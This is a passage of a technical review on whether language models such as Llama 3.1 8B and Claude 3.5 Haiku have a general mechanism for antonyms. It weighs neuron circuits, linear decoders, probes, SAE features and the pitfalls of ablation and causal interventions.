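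An antonym head performs the reversal with its OV matrix, a rule for turning one vector into another, stored in weights that are the same for every prompt. A dictionary trained on activations could have a feature for "hot" where the head reads and a feature for "cold" where it writes, but no feature for the rule that connects them. The rule is in the connections between neurons and features, so even a complete list of the active ones would not contain it.

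## The case that there is no general antonym unit

A language model might produce opposites without any unit that represents antonymy. It could encode facts about particular pairs of words, such as that "hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, belong to different ends of the scale, and often appear together in writing. With enough of these facts, a model could answer "cold" to "hot" and "slow" to "fast" even if the two answers had nothing in common inside the network. The main evidence for this view comes from Arora and colleagues, who looked for an antonym neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and instead found neurons for particular words, languages and scales.

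### How a model could manage without one

A model could answer "cold" when asked for the opposite of "hot" without a general antonym unit. The word "hot" could activate a representation of temperature that raises the scores of "hot", "cold", "warm" and "cool" equally. If other components then lower the score of any word already in the question, "cold" may score highest simply because it is the most common of the remaining words. A model could also store the pair directly, with a neuron that responds to "hot" and raises the score of "cold".

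Neither route is complete, because the model also has to answer "large", not "small", when someone asks for a synonym of "big". Something has to depend on the word "opposite". A stored pair can include that condition. Let o be 1 when the prompt asks for an opposite, and let h be 1 when the word in question is "hot". A neuron that computes

ReLU(o + h − 1)

is active only when both are 1, so it could write "cold" without disturbing other questions about "hot". The network would need at least one such neuron for every word.

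But if all these neurons read o from the same direction in the residual stream, that direction is a general signal for opposites, even if it encodes only the meaning of the word "opposite". The view that there is no general antonym unit is therefore most plausible for the step from "hot" to "cold", which the network might compute separately for each pair or each scale.

### Six words in nine languages

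Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the opposite of big?" and began its reply with "Answer:". They wrote 54 prompts, using six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic). For each prompt, they traced a circuit with RelP, as they had for state capitals. They added up the scores of the five most likely next tokens and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total.

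They then checked whether each neuron's contribution depended on the language, the word or the scale. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For temperature, this is the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random temperature prompt than on a random prompt about something else. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation.

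No neuron encoded the antonym relation across all the prompts. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, and tens encoded the word or its scale. The language neurons were spread over all depths, with a large peak in the final layers. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons were only in the middle. These are some of the clearest examples, where L14/N13885 means neuron 13,885 in layer 14:

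| Neuron | What its automatic description mentions | Label | AUROC | Average contribution with the label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L16/N1694 | The word "hot" | "Hot" | 1.000 | 1.66% | 0.00% |
| L14/N13885 | Degrees Celsius | Temperature | 1.000 | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| L14/N2801 | "Largest", "biggest", "size" | Size | 1.000 | 1.05% | 0.00% |
| L16/N8263 | "Fast" | Speed | 0.972 | 1.13% | 0.00% |

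The scale neurons contribute to answers at both ends of their scales. L14/N2801 contributed 1.34% on average when the question was about "big" and 0.75% when it was about "small". Like the state-capital neuron, it can favour a kind of answer but cannot select the right answer of that kind.

The neurons that distinguish one word from another are harder to interpret, because each of the six words has only one expected answer. A neuron that always responds to "big" in the question would get the same AUROC as one that always helps to write "small". L27/N3345 separated the "big" prompts perfectly and contributed 5% to them, but its description mentions phrases for small or medium things, so it is probably part of the answer. L2/N1709, near the start of the network, looks more like a neuron for the question word. It separated "cold" well, and its description lists forms of the German "kalt" and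 the Spanish "fría".

This is roughly what we would expect if the model went from a word to its scale and then to the answer. For state capitals, the team also changed the neurons' activations and watched the answer change. But for antonyms they report only the neurons' contributions, so we don't know whether Llama would stop answering "small" without its size neuron.

### A contrast neuron that leaves out size

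L19/N1691 is the closest thing to an antonym neuron in these results, judging by its description, "tokens suggesting duality or contrast". But its contribution varies with the scale the prompt tests. It averaged −0.66% on speed prompts and 0.00% on size prompts, and the averages over the remaining prompts imply about −0.40% for temperature.

The neuron's AUROC of 0.889 for size suggests that it was probably part of the circuit on 28 of the 54 prompts, none of them about size. This is the AUROC we would get if its contribution was zero on all 18 size prompts and negative on 28 of the other 36. Each size prompt would then score higher than 28 of the other prompts and tie with 8, and counting each tie as half gives (28 + 4)/36 = 0.889. A zero may only mean that the contribution fell below the 0.5% threshold, so the neuron could still have been weakly active on those prompts.

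The negative sign means that the neuron lowered the combined score of the five most likely tokens. This is weaker evidence against a role in producing opposites than it seems, because the five tokens may include the word from the question. A neuron that suppressed "fast" would get a negative score even though it helped the model answer "slow". A neuron that suppressed "slow" would also get a negative score, so the two cannot be told apart from the total.

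L12/N8459 is another candidate. Its description mentions questions about word associations, and its contribution averaged −4.63% on the English prompts and −1.78% on the rest. The analysis counts it as an English neuron because its contribution was more negative on every English prompt than on any prompt in another language. But all the English prompts ask for an opposite, so the data cannot show whether it responds to English, to questions about words, or to requests for opposites in English. Some of the hundreds of language neurons could be antonym neurons for one language.

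### What the null result excludes

The experiment is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has no antonym neuron comparable to its state-capital neuron, which was active on every prompt and had a large effect on the answer. But the experiment could have missed a weaker antonym neuron. Even the clear temperature neuron contributed only about twice the threshold, so a general antonym neuron with half that influence could be missing from most of the circuits.

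The 54 prompts also contain only three pairs of opposites, all gradable adjectives, so testing on them could not establish whether a general unit also worked for "dead" and "alive" or "buy" and "sell". They contain no requests for synonyms, so a neuron active on all 54 might have responded to any question about a word's meaning. The design was therefore poorly suited to identifying an antonym neuron, even if one exists. AUROC could not be used to identify one either, because it compares prompts that have a label with prompts that lack it, and every prompt had the label "antonym".

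The search covered only individual MLP neurons, so it could have missed a direction spread over thousands of them or a signal in the attention heads. The experiment therefore counts against a local code for antonymy in one model but provides little evidence about a distributed code.

### Why Claude had antonym features and Llama had no antonym neuron

Claude 3.5 Haiku, given almost the same prompt, had a group of antonym features that were active in English, French and Chinese. The two models may represent antonyms differently. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares far more features between languages than a smaller model does, so Llama, with 8 billion parameters, may have separate signals for opposites in different languages. Nobody can check this directly because Claude's neurons are not public.

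The units of analysis differ too. The antonym features in Claude come from a dictionary of 30 million features, about 65 times the number of neurons in Llama. Each feature reads a direction in the residual stream, and many components can contribute to that direction. Researchers also grouped these features by hand. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand for the Dallas question, but for antonyms they looked for a single neuron that covered six words and nine languages. Lindsey and colleagues did not require any single feature in Claude to cover that range.

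Attention probably accounts for part of the difference. In Claude, the antonym features act at least partly by making certain heads attend to "small". RelP holds attention patterns constant, so it would not measure this effect for a neuron in Llama that worked the same way, and might leave the neuron out of the circuit. The state-capital neuron is easier to find because it can push the answer towards capitals without changing what any head attends to. A search through neurons would also miss the five antonym heads that Elhelo and Geva found in Llama's weights.

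The two experiments used different units and treated attention differently, which is enough to explain their results even if the models work in much the same way. The Llama experiment is therefore weak evidence against the Claude features, though it makes a single general neuron less likely.

### Have models memorised the pairs?

If models learn opposites pair by pair, they have plenty of material. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, counted how often related words occur in the same sentence in 17.7 million sentences of American English. To avoid the bias of pointwise mutual information towards rare words, the team used another score:

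G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E).

The sum covers sentences with both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. For each kind, O is the actual number of sentences and E is the number expected by chance. Suppose that in a million sentences, two common words each appear 1,000 times and share 50 sentences, while two rare words each appear twice and share one. The rare pair has higher mutual information (12.4 against 3.9, with natural logarithms), even though its words appear together only once. G² is higher for the common pair (about 298 against 24).

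For adjectives, the average G² was 2,309 for antonyms, 120 for synonyms and 9 for unrelated words. Antonyms also had the highest average among nouns, verbs and adverbs. The average for noun antonyms, 11,144, is high largely because of two extreme pairs, "parent"/"child" and "man"/"woman". More than 90% of the antonym pairs that occurred together more often than chance had a preferred order, with a slight tendency for the more common word to come first. Antonyms were also closer together than other related words, though the difference was small for adjectives, with an average gap of 14 words for antonyms and 17 for synonyms.

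A list of opposites would also be short, since one entry per word would cover most cases. In the same data, the more common word of an antonym pair had one antonym on average, while the averages for the other relations ranged from 1.7 to 6.7 related words. Cao and colleagues warn that language models may use co-occurrence as a shortcut when completing sentences about opposites, but did not test any models.

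An earlier study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024), compared people with BERT, RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and Llama 3 on six relations. The models did best on antonymy by a wide margin. The best model scored 0.57 for correct antonyms, compared with 0.90 for people, while the best model scores for the other relations were typically around 0.30. Antonyms are also the pairs that occur together most often. The result therefore fits memorisation, but it would also occur if frequent pairs helped a model learn a general rule.

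The team also tested whether models could give a pair in both directions. For 67% of antonym pairs, each word was among Llama 3 70B's top five answers when the prompt contained the other, compared with 88% for people. A model that had learned only "hot, then cold" would fail this test, but a model could pass it either by storing both directions or by applying a general rule. To distinguish between these, researchers would need opposites that the model has rarely or never seen together, and neither of these studies used such pairs.

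Co-occurrence may itself help a model form a general representation of a relation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two sides of factual relations appear together in the training data of GPT-J and of OLMo, a family of models with public data. The higher the average count for a relation, the more likely the model was to have a single linear map for the whole relation. Above a certain frequency, a good map was very likely even early in training. If antonymy works in the same way, the abundance of pairs like "hot and cold" is as much a reason to expect a shared map as to expect a list of individual pairs.

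### Negated adjectives in older models

In *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, Hénot-Mortier (2024) doubts that language models encode antonymy abstractly. The study uses an asymmetry in how people understand negation. "He is not tall" suggests that he is fairly short, but "he is not short" does not suggest as strongly that he is tall. "He is not tall. She too is short" should therefore sound more natural than "He is not short. She too is tall". Hénot-Mortier built such sentences from 107 pairs of adjectives and measured how improbable they were under four models.

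GPT-2, BERT and XLNet showed the expected preference, but RoBERTa did not. In GPT-2, the preference came from the first adjective, although the inference should affect the second. It also seemed to depend on how common the adjectives were, since positive adjectives are more frequent than negative ones. Hénot-Mortier also compared the models' vectors for phrases. "Not tall" should be close to "short", but in a two-dimensional plot the negated adjectives clustered together, away from the plain ones.

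This clustering is partly a result of the method, which averages the vectors of each phrase's tokens. Every negated phrase therefore includes a vector for "not", which pulls the averages in the same direction. The study's main limitation is that it tests what models infer from negation, and a model could easily give "short" as the opposite of "tall" but miss the subtle difference between "not tall" and "not short". The models tested are also much older and weaker than Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results provide little evidence about whether the newer models have a general antonym unit.

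### The difference between two words

The logistic regression with which Luisto failed to tell antonyms from synonyms worked on the difference between the two words' vectors. Part of this failure is inevitable if the order of the words in each pair is arbitrary. The difference d for "hot, cold" becomes −d for "cold, hot", so any weights w that count d as evidence for antonymy count the reversed pair as evidence against it:

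w · (−d) = −(w · d).

A curved boundary can avoid this, for example by using the size of w · d and ignoring its sign. The poor result therefore rules out a shared direction with a consistent sign, which was already unlikely because antonymy is symmetric. Antonyms may still have some other common form.

The results for a shallow neural network are more useful here because they suggest how much a classifier gains from memorising words. Depending on the source of the vectors, its accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test pairs contained only new words, and between 0.81 and 0.91 when words could appear in both the training and the test pairs. Some of the network's apparent skill at recognising antonyms therefore came from knowing particular words, but in most cases much of it carried over to new ones.

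Luisto also used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the vector differences for antonyms, synonyms and randomly re-paired words. The points formed a loop, or "swirl", in which antonyms and synonyms occupied mostly separate stretches. The loop suggests a shared but curved structure, and it appeared with several kinds of word vectors. But it disappeared when Luisto changed the measure of distance, and Luisto has no explanation for it. The vectors also represent words outside any sentence. Context inside a model seems to help separate antonyms. Diera and Scherp found that a flat boundary could separate them in the activations of even small models.

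### Do linear decoders capture relations or properties?

A single matrix that maps many words to their opposites would be direct evidence against a separate mechanism for each pair. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices for 47 relations, including the antonyms of adjectives. They approximated everything a model does between the middle-layer vector s for a word and the final vector for the answer by

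R(s) = Ws + b.

To find W, they measured how small changes in s alter the final vector and averaged the resulting matrix, called the Jacobian, over eight examples. They then applied the result to new words and checked whether it predicted the same answer as the full model. The predictions matched for most of the words in 48% of the relations. A shift alone, s + b, did much worse. Some relations, such as a company's chief executive, had no good linear decoder even though the model answered correctly, so a model can handle a relation reliably without a simple map for it.

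In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether these decoders are specific to their relations by applying each one to the words of every other relation. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable, with about 65% of answers correct in any combination. Decoders whose answers were countries also worked on one another's words. They conclude that a linear decoder mostly extracts a coarse property, such as gender or country, and does not encode a particular relation.

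They also found that they could compress the 47 matrices, which have about 788 million entries in total, into fewer than a million shared parameters and still get more accurate answers than the baselines gave. If each relation had a separate mechanism, the matrices would have less structure to share. The shared version worked on new relations only if they were very close to ones it had been trained on, except in arithmetic, where it averaged 96% accuracy on unseen relations such as adding or subtracting a particular number.

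Antonymy was one of the coarse properties, so this finding supports the sceptics less than it first seems to. A decoder for "capital of" or "antonym of" may be less specific than its name suggests, but decoders for the antonyms of adjectives and of nouns worked well on each other's words and poorly on relations that had nothing to do with opposites. The team saw similar groups of related decoders in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

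"Property" is an odd name for what these antonym decoders share. A country decoder can read "France" from the vector for the Eiffel Tower because being in France is a fact about the tower, and it can output "France" for many other landmarks too. An antonym decoder has to output a different word for almost every input, so it must transform the word's vector in some consistent way, since a list of adjective pairs would not help it with nouns.

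There are two reasons for caution. First, the test counts only the first token of the answer, so a decoder could score well on pairs like "possible" and "impossible" by learning to produce a negative prefix. Christ and colleagues found a similar coincidence when the decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, many of which begin with the same token as the adjective. Second, a decoder summarises many layers at once. It shows that their combined effect is similar for many words, but the model may have no single component that does what the decoder does.

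### Opposites of new words

Researchers can take a signal from some words and use it to produce the opposites of others, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Function vectors produce opposites this way in open models, and Claude's antonym features still produced them in three languages when researchers replaced "small" with "hot". Knowledge of particular pairs cannot explain why the same signal works for words it was not taken from.

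However, this general signal only indicates that an opposite is needed, so it could activate thousands of stored pairs as easily as one general rule. The cross-language evidence from Claude doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, since the features for "large" could come from a stored pair that all three languages share.

The antonym decoders and the heads whose weights turn words into their opposites are better evidence for a general step, although neither covers every pair. Other heads and the MLP layers may supply the remaining opposites, some from stored pairs. If so, Llama could have a general signal for opposites, a partly general way of finding them, and separate neurons for "hot", "big" and "fast".

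## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Arora and colleagues found no antonym neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but Diera and Scherp showed that a probe on the same model's activations can recognise antonym pairs almost perfectly. These results are compatible because a probe can combine thousands of coordinates, and because Diera and Scherp's prompt already contained both words, whereas Arora and colleagues asked the model to produce the second one. The dispute is about whether the model ever uses the information that the probe reads.

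If two coordinates of the residual stream hold 3 and 5, a linear probe with a weight of 1 on each outputs 8, even if the network never adds them. Similarly, a probe might be able to classify "hot" and "cold" as opposites from the model's representations of the two words, even if no component of the model compares them.

### What probes find in three models

Diera and Scherp studied Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6, 12 and 32 blocks. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: antonymy, synonymy, hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). They added 1,000 random pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". At each block, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and trained a logistic regression to choose among the five classes.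 No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. These are the probes' accuracies at the best layer for each class:

| Class | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random pairs | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Guessing would give about 0.2. Antonymy is the easiest relation in all three models, and synonymy is the hardest.

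Diera and Scherp conclude that the signal is diffuse and mostly in the middle layers, but it is safer to conclude that antonymy is readable from most of the network. They point to the middle because the average layer number, weighted by accuracy, falls about halfway through each network. But this average would be near the halfway point for any property that a probe can read about equally well in every layer. In Llama, accuracy on antonyms averages 0.91 over all layers. Even if it rose steadily from 0.82 in the first layer to 1.00 in the last, the weighted average would be only 52% of the way through. Antonymy is also readable from more than one component, since probes on the attention output or the MLP output alone did almost as well as probes on the whole residual stream.

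Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, does not reveal the relation. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, it was close to 1 for all kinds of word pairs, including unrelated words. A probe can still succeed because it can ignore what all the vectors share. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but a probe that reads only the second number separates them perfectly.

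### Prefixes and word classes

A probe may also succeed by reading something that merely accompanies antonymy. Diera and Scherp excluded words with capitals or hyphens and words of one or two letters, but pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy" or "possible" and "impossible" would pass this filter. A probe that learned from "happy, unhappy" that "un-" and a repeated stem indicate antonymy could apply the rule to "likely, unlikely", even if the training and test sets shared no words. Averaging over tokens may help the probe do this, because models often split a prefixed word into pieces, and "un" then contributes its own vector.

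Diera and Scherp do not report accuracy without such pairs, but the overall accuracies limit how much prefixes could explain. Suppose that half the antonym pairs had a negative prefix and the probe got all of them right. It would still need to get 96% of the other half right to reach its overall accuracy of 0.98 in Llama, but only 36% to reach its overall accuracy in Pythia. Prefixes could therefore account for much of the result in Pythia, the smallest model, but probably not for most of it in Llama.

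Part of speech is another possible clue. Two thirds of the dataset are nouns and 11% are adjectives. WordNet gives adjectives no hypernyms or hyponyms, so a probe that detects an adjective pair can rule out two of the five classes without comparing the words' meanings.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the usual check for such shortcuts. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for the word in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

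A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its part-of-speech accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

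*Probing via Prompting* (2022) offers an objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. Random labels depend on which word is present, and a model's activations contain that information. A high score on these labels may therefore reflect both how easy words are to identify in the activations and how well the probe memorises.

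Hewitt and Liang's control task would not help with the antonym probes. A probe can learn random word labels only for words in its training set, and the test pairs contain none of those words, so every probe would score at chance. A useful control has to target the suspected shortcut. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have relied on position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B.

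For antonyms, the equivalent would be to shuffle the relation labels among pairs with the same word class and pattern of prefixes. A probe that reads only prefixes and word classes would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, while one that reads antonymy would do worse.

### Words from separate sentences

Results from the same Llama model look very different when the two words come from separate sentences. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took a vector for "day" from one sentence and a vector for "night" from another, and excluded pairs that occurred in the same sentence. The model therefore could not compare the words, and the probe had to find the relation in their separate vectors.

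For words w and v with vectors e_w and e_v, the probe gives each relation r the score

z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v,

where W_r is a learned matrix. It then chooses the relation with the highest score. This form suits antonymy better than a linear probe on the difference between two vectors. If "hot" is (1, 1) and "cold" is (−1, 1), as in the earlier example of a reflection, the matrix diag(−1, 1) gives "hot, cold" a score of 2 and "hot, hot" a score of 0. Reversing the order of the pair does not change its score.

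Cao and colleagues took only nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked each word's WordNet sense, and kept the words in the training and test sets separate. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the pairs that have a relation and is right about most of the pairs it labels with that relation. They then subtracted the score that a probe got when trained on random vectors, to remove what a probe can gain from label frequencies alone.

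For antonymy, Llama scored 0.15 after this correction. Two other language models, ModernBERT and LLaDA, scored 0.07 and 0.04. The best score, 0.16, came from fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Llama did better on hypernymy (0.25) and on the part-whole relation (0.27 in one direction and 0.21 in the other). The probe was also inconsistent about the order of the words in a pair. The share of antonym pairs it labelled correctly in both orders was only 5 percentage points above the control in Llama and 12 points above it in fastText.

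The low scores could reflect a shortage of data. The dataset had 137 pairs of antonym senses, although many occurred in thousands of sentence combinations. In each round of testing, the researchers held out a quarter of the words and dropped any pair with only one word held out. On average, that would leave about 77 sense pairs for training and 9 for testing. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the matrix for antonymy alone has nearly 17 million weights. A suitable matrix might exist even though the probe could not learn it from so few examples.

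Still, fastText had just as few pairs and did as well as Llama, so Llama's vectors for separate words may contain little more about antonymy than ordinary word vectors. If so, the 0.98 Diera and Scherp found would come largely from what Llama computes when both words are in the same text. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two studies also differ in their words, layers and measures of success. Cao and colleagues add that a model might not use the knowledge a probe detects, and might do well on a task without it.

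### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can test whether information matters for a result by adding it to the model or removing it. A set of features is sufficient if adding it produces a result that was absent, and necessary if removing it makes the result disappear. For example, adding the antonym function vector is sufficient to make GPT-J give antonyms for about half of the test words. Ablating an antonym head tests whether that head is necessary.

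Diera and Scherp tested both properties with SAE features, but they measured the effect on the probe's decision. They trained a linear probe on the 32,768 features of an SAE and ranked the features by their absolute weights for each relation. They then chose the smallest set, from a fixed list of sizes, that had at least 90% of the effect of the top 327 features. This gave 256 features for Llama and 296 for each of the smaller models.

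For a relation t and a sentence x, they measured how far the probe prefers t to the other relations:

LD(x) = logit(t) − max logit(c), over relations c other than t,

where a logit is the score that the probe gives a class. The maximum leaves out the random class. They then computed

sufficiency = LD(x with the features injected) − LD(x), for random pairs,

necessity = LD(x with the features set to zero) − LD(x), for pairs with relation t.

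A large positive value in the first test supports sufficiency, and a large negative value in the second supports necessity. They also counted how often the probe's preferred relation changed. For antonymy, at the layer with the strongest effect, the results were:

| Change in the probe's decision | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs that switch to "antonym" after injection (net) | 16% | 3% | 79% |
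| Antonym pairs that lose the label after removal | 21% | 13% | 62% |

In Llama, antonymy had the largest changes of the four relations on both measures. Changing random sets of 256 features had less than a tenth of the effect in all three models, so the choice of features matters.

A random pair counts toward the 79% if the injection makes "antonym" score higher than every other relation, even if "random" still scores highest. Suppose the probe gives a pair scores of 5 for "random", 1 for "synonym" and 0 for "antonym", and the injection raises the antonym score to 3. The pair counts as switched, but the full probe would still classify it as unrelated.

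### A probe tested with its own weights

The design is also partly circular. Diera and Scherp chose the features by their weights in a linear probe and then measured the effect on that probe. The probe's score for antonymy is

logit = b + Σ w_i f_i,

where f_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. Setting a group of features to zero subtracts their terms w_i f_i from the sum. If three features have the same activation and weights of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1, removing the first must change the score 20 times as much as removing either of the others. This follows from the choice of features, whether or not Llama uses them. Nothing in Llama runs between the intervention and the measurement.

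The weak effects in GPT-2 show that the stronger effects in Llama were not guaranteed. A few hundred features account for much of the probe's evidence in Llama, while in GPT-2 the evidence seems to be spread across more features. But 256 features, though possibly a small share of the dictionary, may be a large share of those active on a short sentence. Diera and Scherp limit their conclusion to the probe and claim no effect on the words the model predicts.

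Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the direction of an antonym detector in Gemma, which weakened the executor feature later in the model. This is better evidence that a model uses its recognition of antonyms.

### Information that survives ablation

When removing features makes a probe fail, the information may still be there in another form. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a network that stores the same value y in two coordinates, (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second. Diera and Scherp kept their probe fixed, so we cannot tell from their 62% whether a new probe could still recognise antonyms without the 256 features.

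Jiang studied small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the direction used by a probe was removed, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. A more thorough method is to keep removing directions, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all these directions from the running model then tests whether it depends on the information. Removing many directions damages a model whatever they encode, so Jiang compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

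Removing more directions changed the conclusion for a task in which the model has to determine whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. In Pythia-160M, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for random directions. The model's performance therefore depended on information that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed, and some of that information survived even the larger removal.

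Jiang also found that, on the bracket task, a probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction harmed performance most at layer 7. High probe accuracy for antonymy at a given layer would therefore be poor evidence that Llama uses the relation there, if it uses it at all.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested directly whether the units that are best for reading a property are the ones a model uses. They worked with a multilingual version of BERT and properties such as tense, number and gender. What they call neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. They compared three ways of ranking these coordinates:

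- by the absolute weights of a linear probe, which is also how Diera and Scherp ranked SAE features
- by how much each coordinate improves a probe that models every coordinate with a bell curve
- by how much a coordinate's average differs between, say, singular and plural words, with no probe at all

The bell-curve ranking was the best for reading a property from a small set of coordinates. The linear probe was more accurate with the coordinates this ranking chose than with those its own ranking chose. To find out which coordinates the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov moved the top-ranked ones towards their averages for the other value of the property, such as from present to past tense. They then counted how often the model's output changed only in that property, for example from "makes" to "made".

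The ranking without a probe usually worked best. For Spanish number in the last layer, it produced the intended change in 40% of cases with 80 coordinates, compared with 23% with 150 for the linear probe's ranking and 16% with 140 for the bell-curve ranking. For English tense, however, the linear probe's ranking changed slightly more words than the ranking without a probe, though it needed about twice as many coordinates. The coordinates that encode a property overlap with those the model uses but are not identical to them. The 256 features with the largest probe weights in Llama may therefore include some that the model uses for antonymy and others that it does not use.

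The type of intervention made an even larger difference. Moving 50 coordinates towards the opposite gender changed 49% of the model's Spanish outputs, and 37% of all outputs changed only in gender. Ablating the same number of coordinates, by setting them to zero, changed just 1%. Someone who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the model did not use these coordinates.

### Backup components and counterweights

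Ablation can also understate a component's role because other components make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, though the repair was incomplete and varied from head to head.

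Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating them reduces the score gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

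To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. A head's score is how much more its ablation changes the output in the second case than in the first. These scores separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the primary components are removed. Removing a single antonym head could similarly have little effect because other heads replace it. The relation neurons in Llama 2 compensated for one another's removal in this way.

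Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain the same effect without dormant backups. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Many later components push against these neurons all the time. When the neurons' signal weakens, so does the opposition, which makes it look as if the later components had come to the rescue. Ahmad and colleagues describe a later component's contribution as

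E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the original signal, γ is negative for a component that opposes it, and "own" is what the component contributes when λ is zero. Of 81 later components, 52 were such counterweights and 16 strengthened the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test on the task with names also followed this law, and all seven were counterweights. If this account is right, researchers could find many apparent backups in the intact model.

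The scale λ also shows why zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. It is 1 at a component's normal activation, 0 halfway to its activation on a contrasting prompt, and −1 at the contrasting activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on requests for antonyms and 2 on requests for synonyms, so that λ = 0 at an activation of 3. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −3, which goes far beyond removing the difference between the two tasks. If the neuron's average over ordinary text is 1, mean ablation corresponds to λ = −2, so it isn't a neutral test either.

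### Activations that the model never produces

An intervention can also overstate a component's role by putting the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

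Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Some shifts are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. Others can activate a normally inactive pathway, which may produce the answer the researchers expected. The intervention then appears to confirm a mechanism the model does not normally use.

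Grant and colleagues mention the experiments on Claude as a possible case, since Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15. The swap from antonym to synonym needed features well above their normal strength, so an unusual pathway could also have contributed to it. This risk is lower for the antonym function vector because it is built from outputs that the heads produce on real lists of antonyms, although GPT-J does not itself add all ten outputs at a single layer.

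## Whether the answer depends on the prompt format or the dictionary

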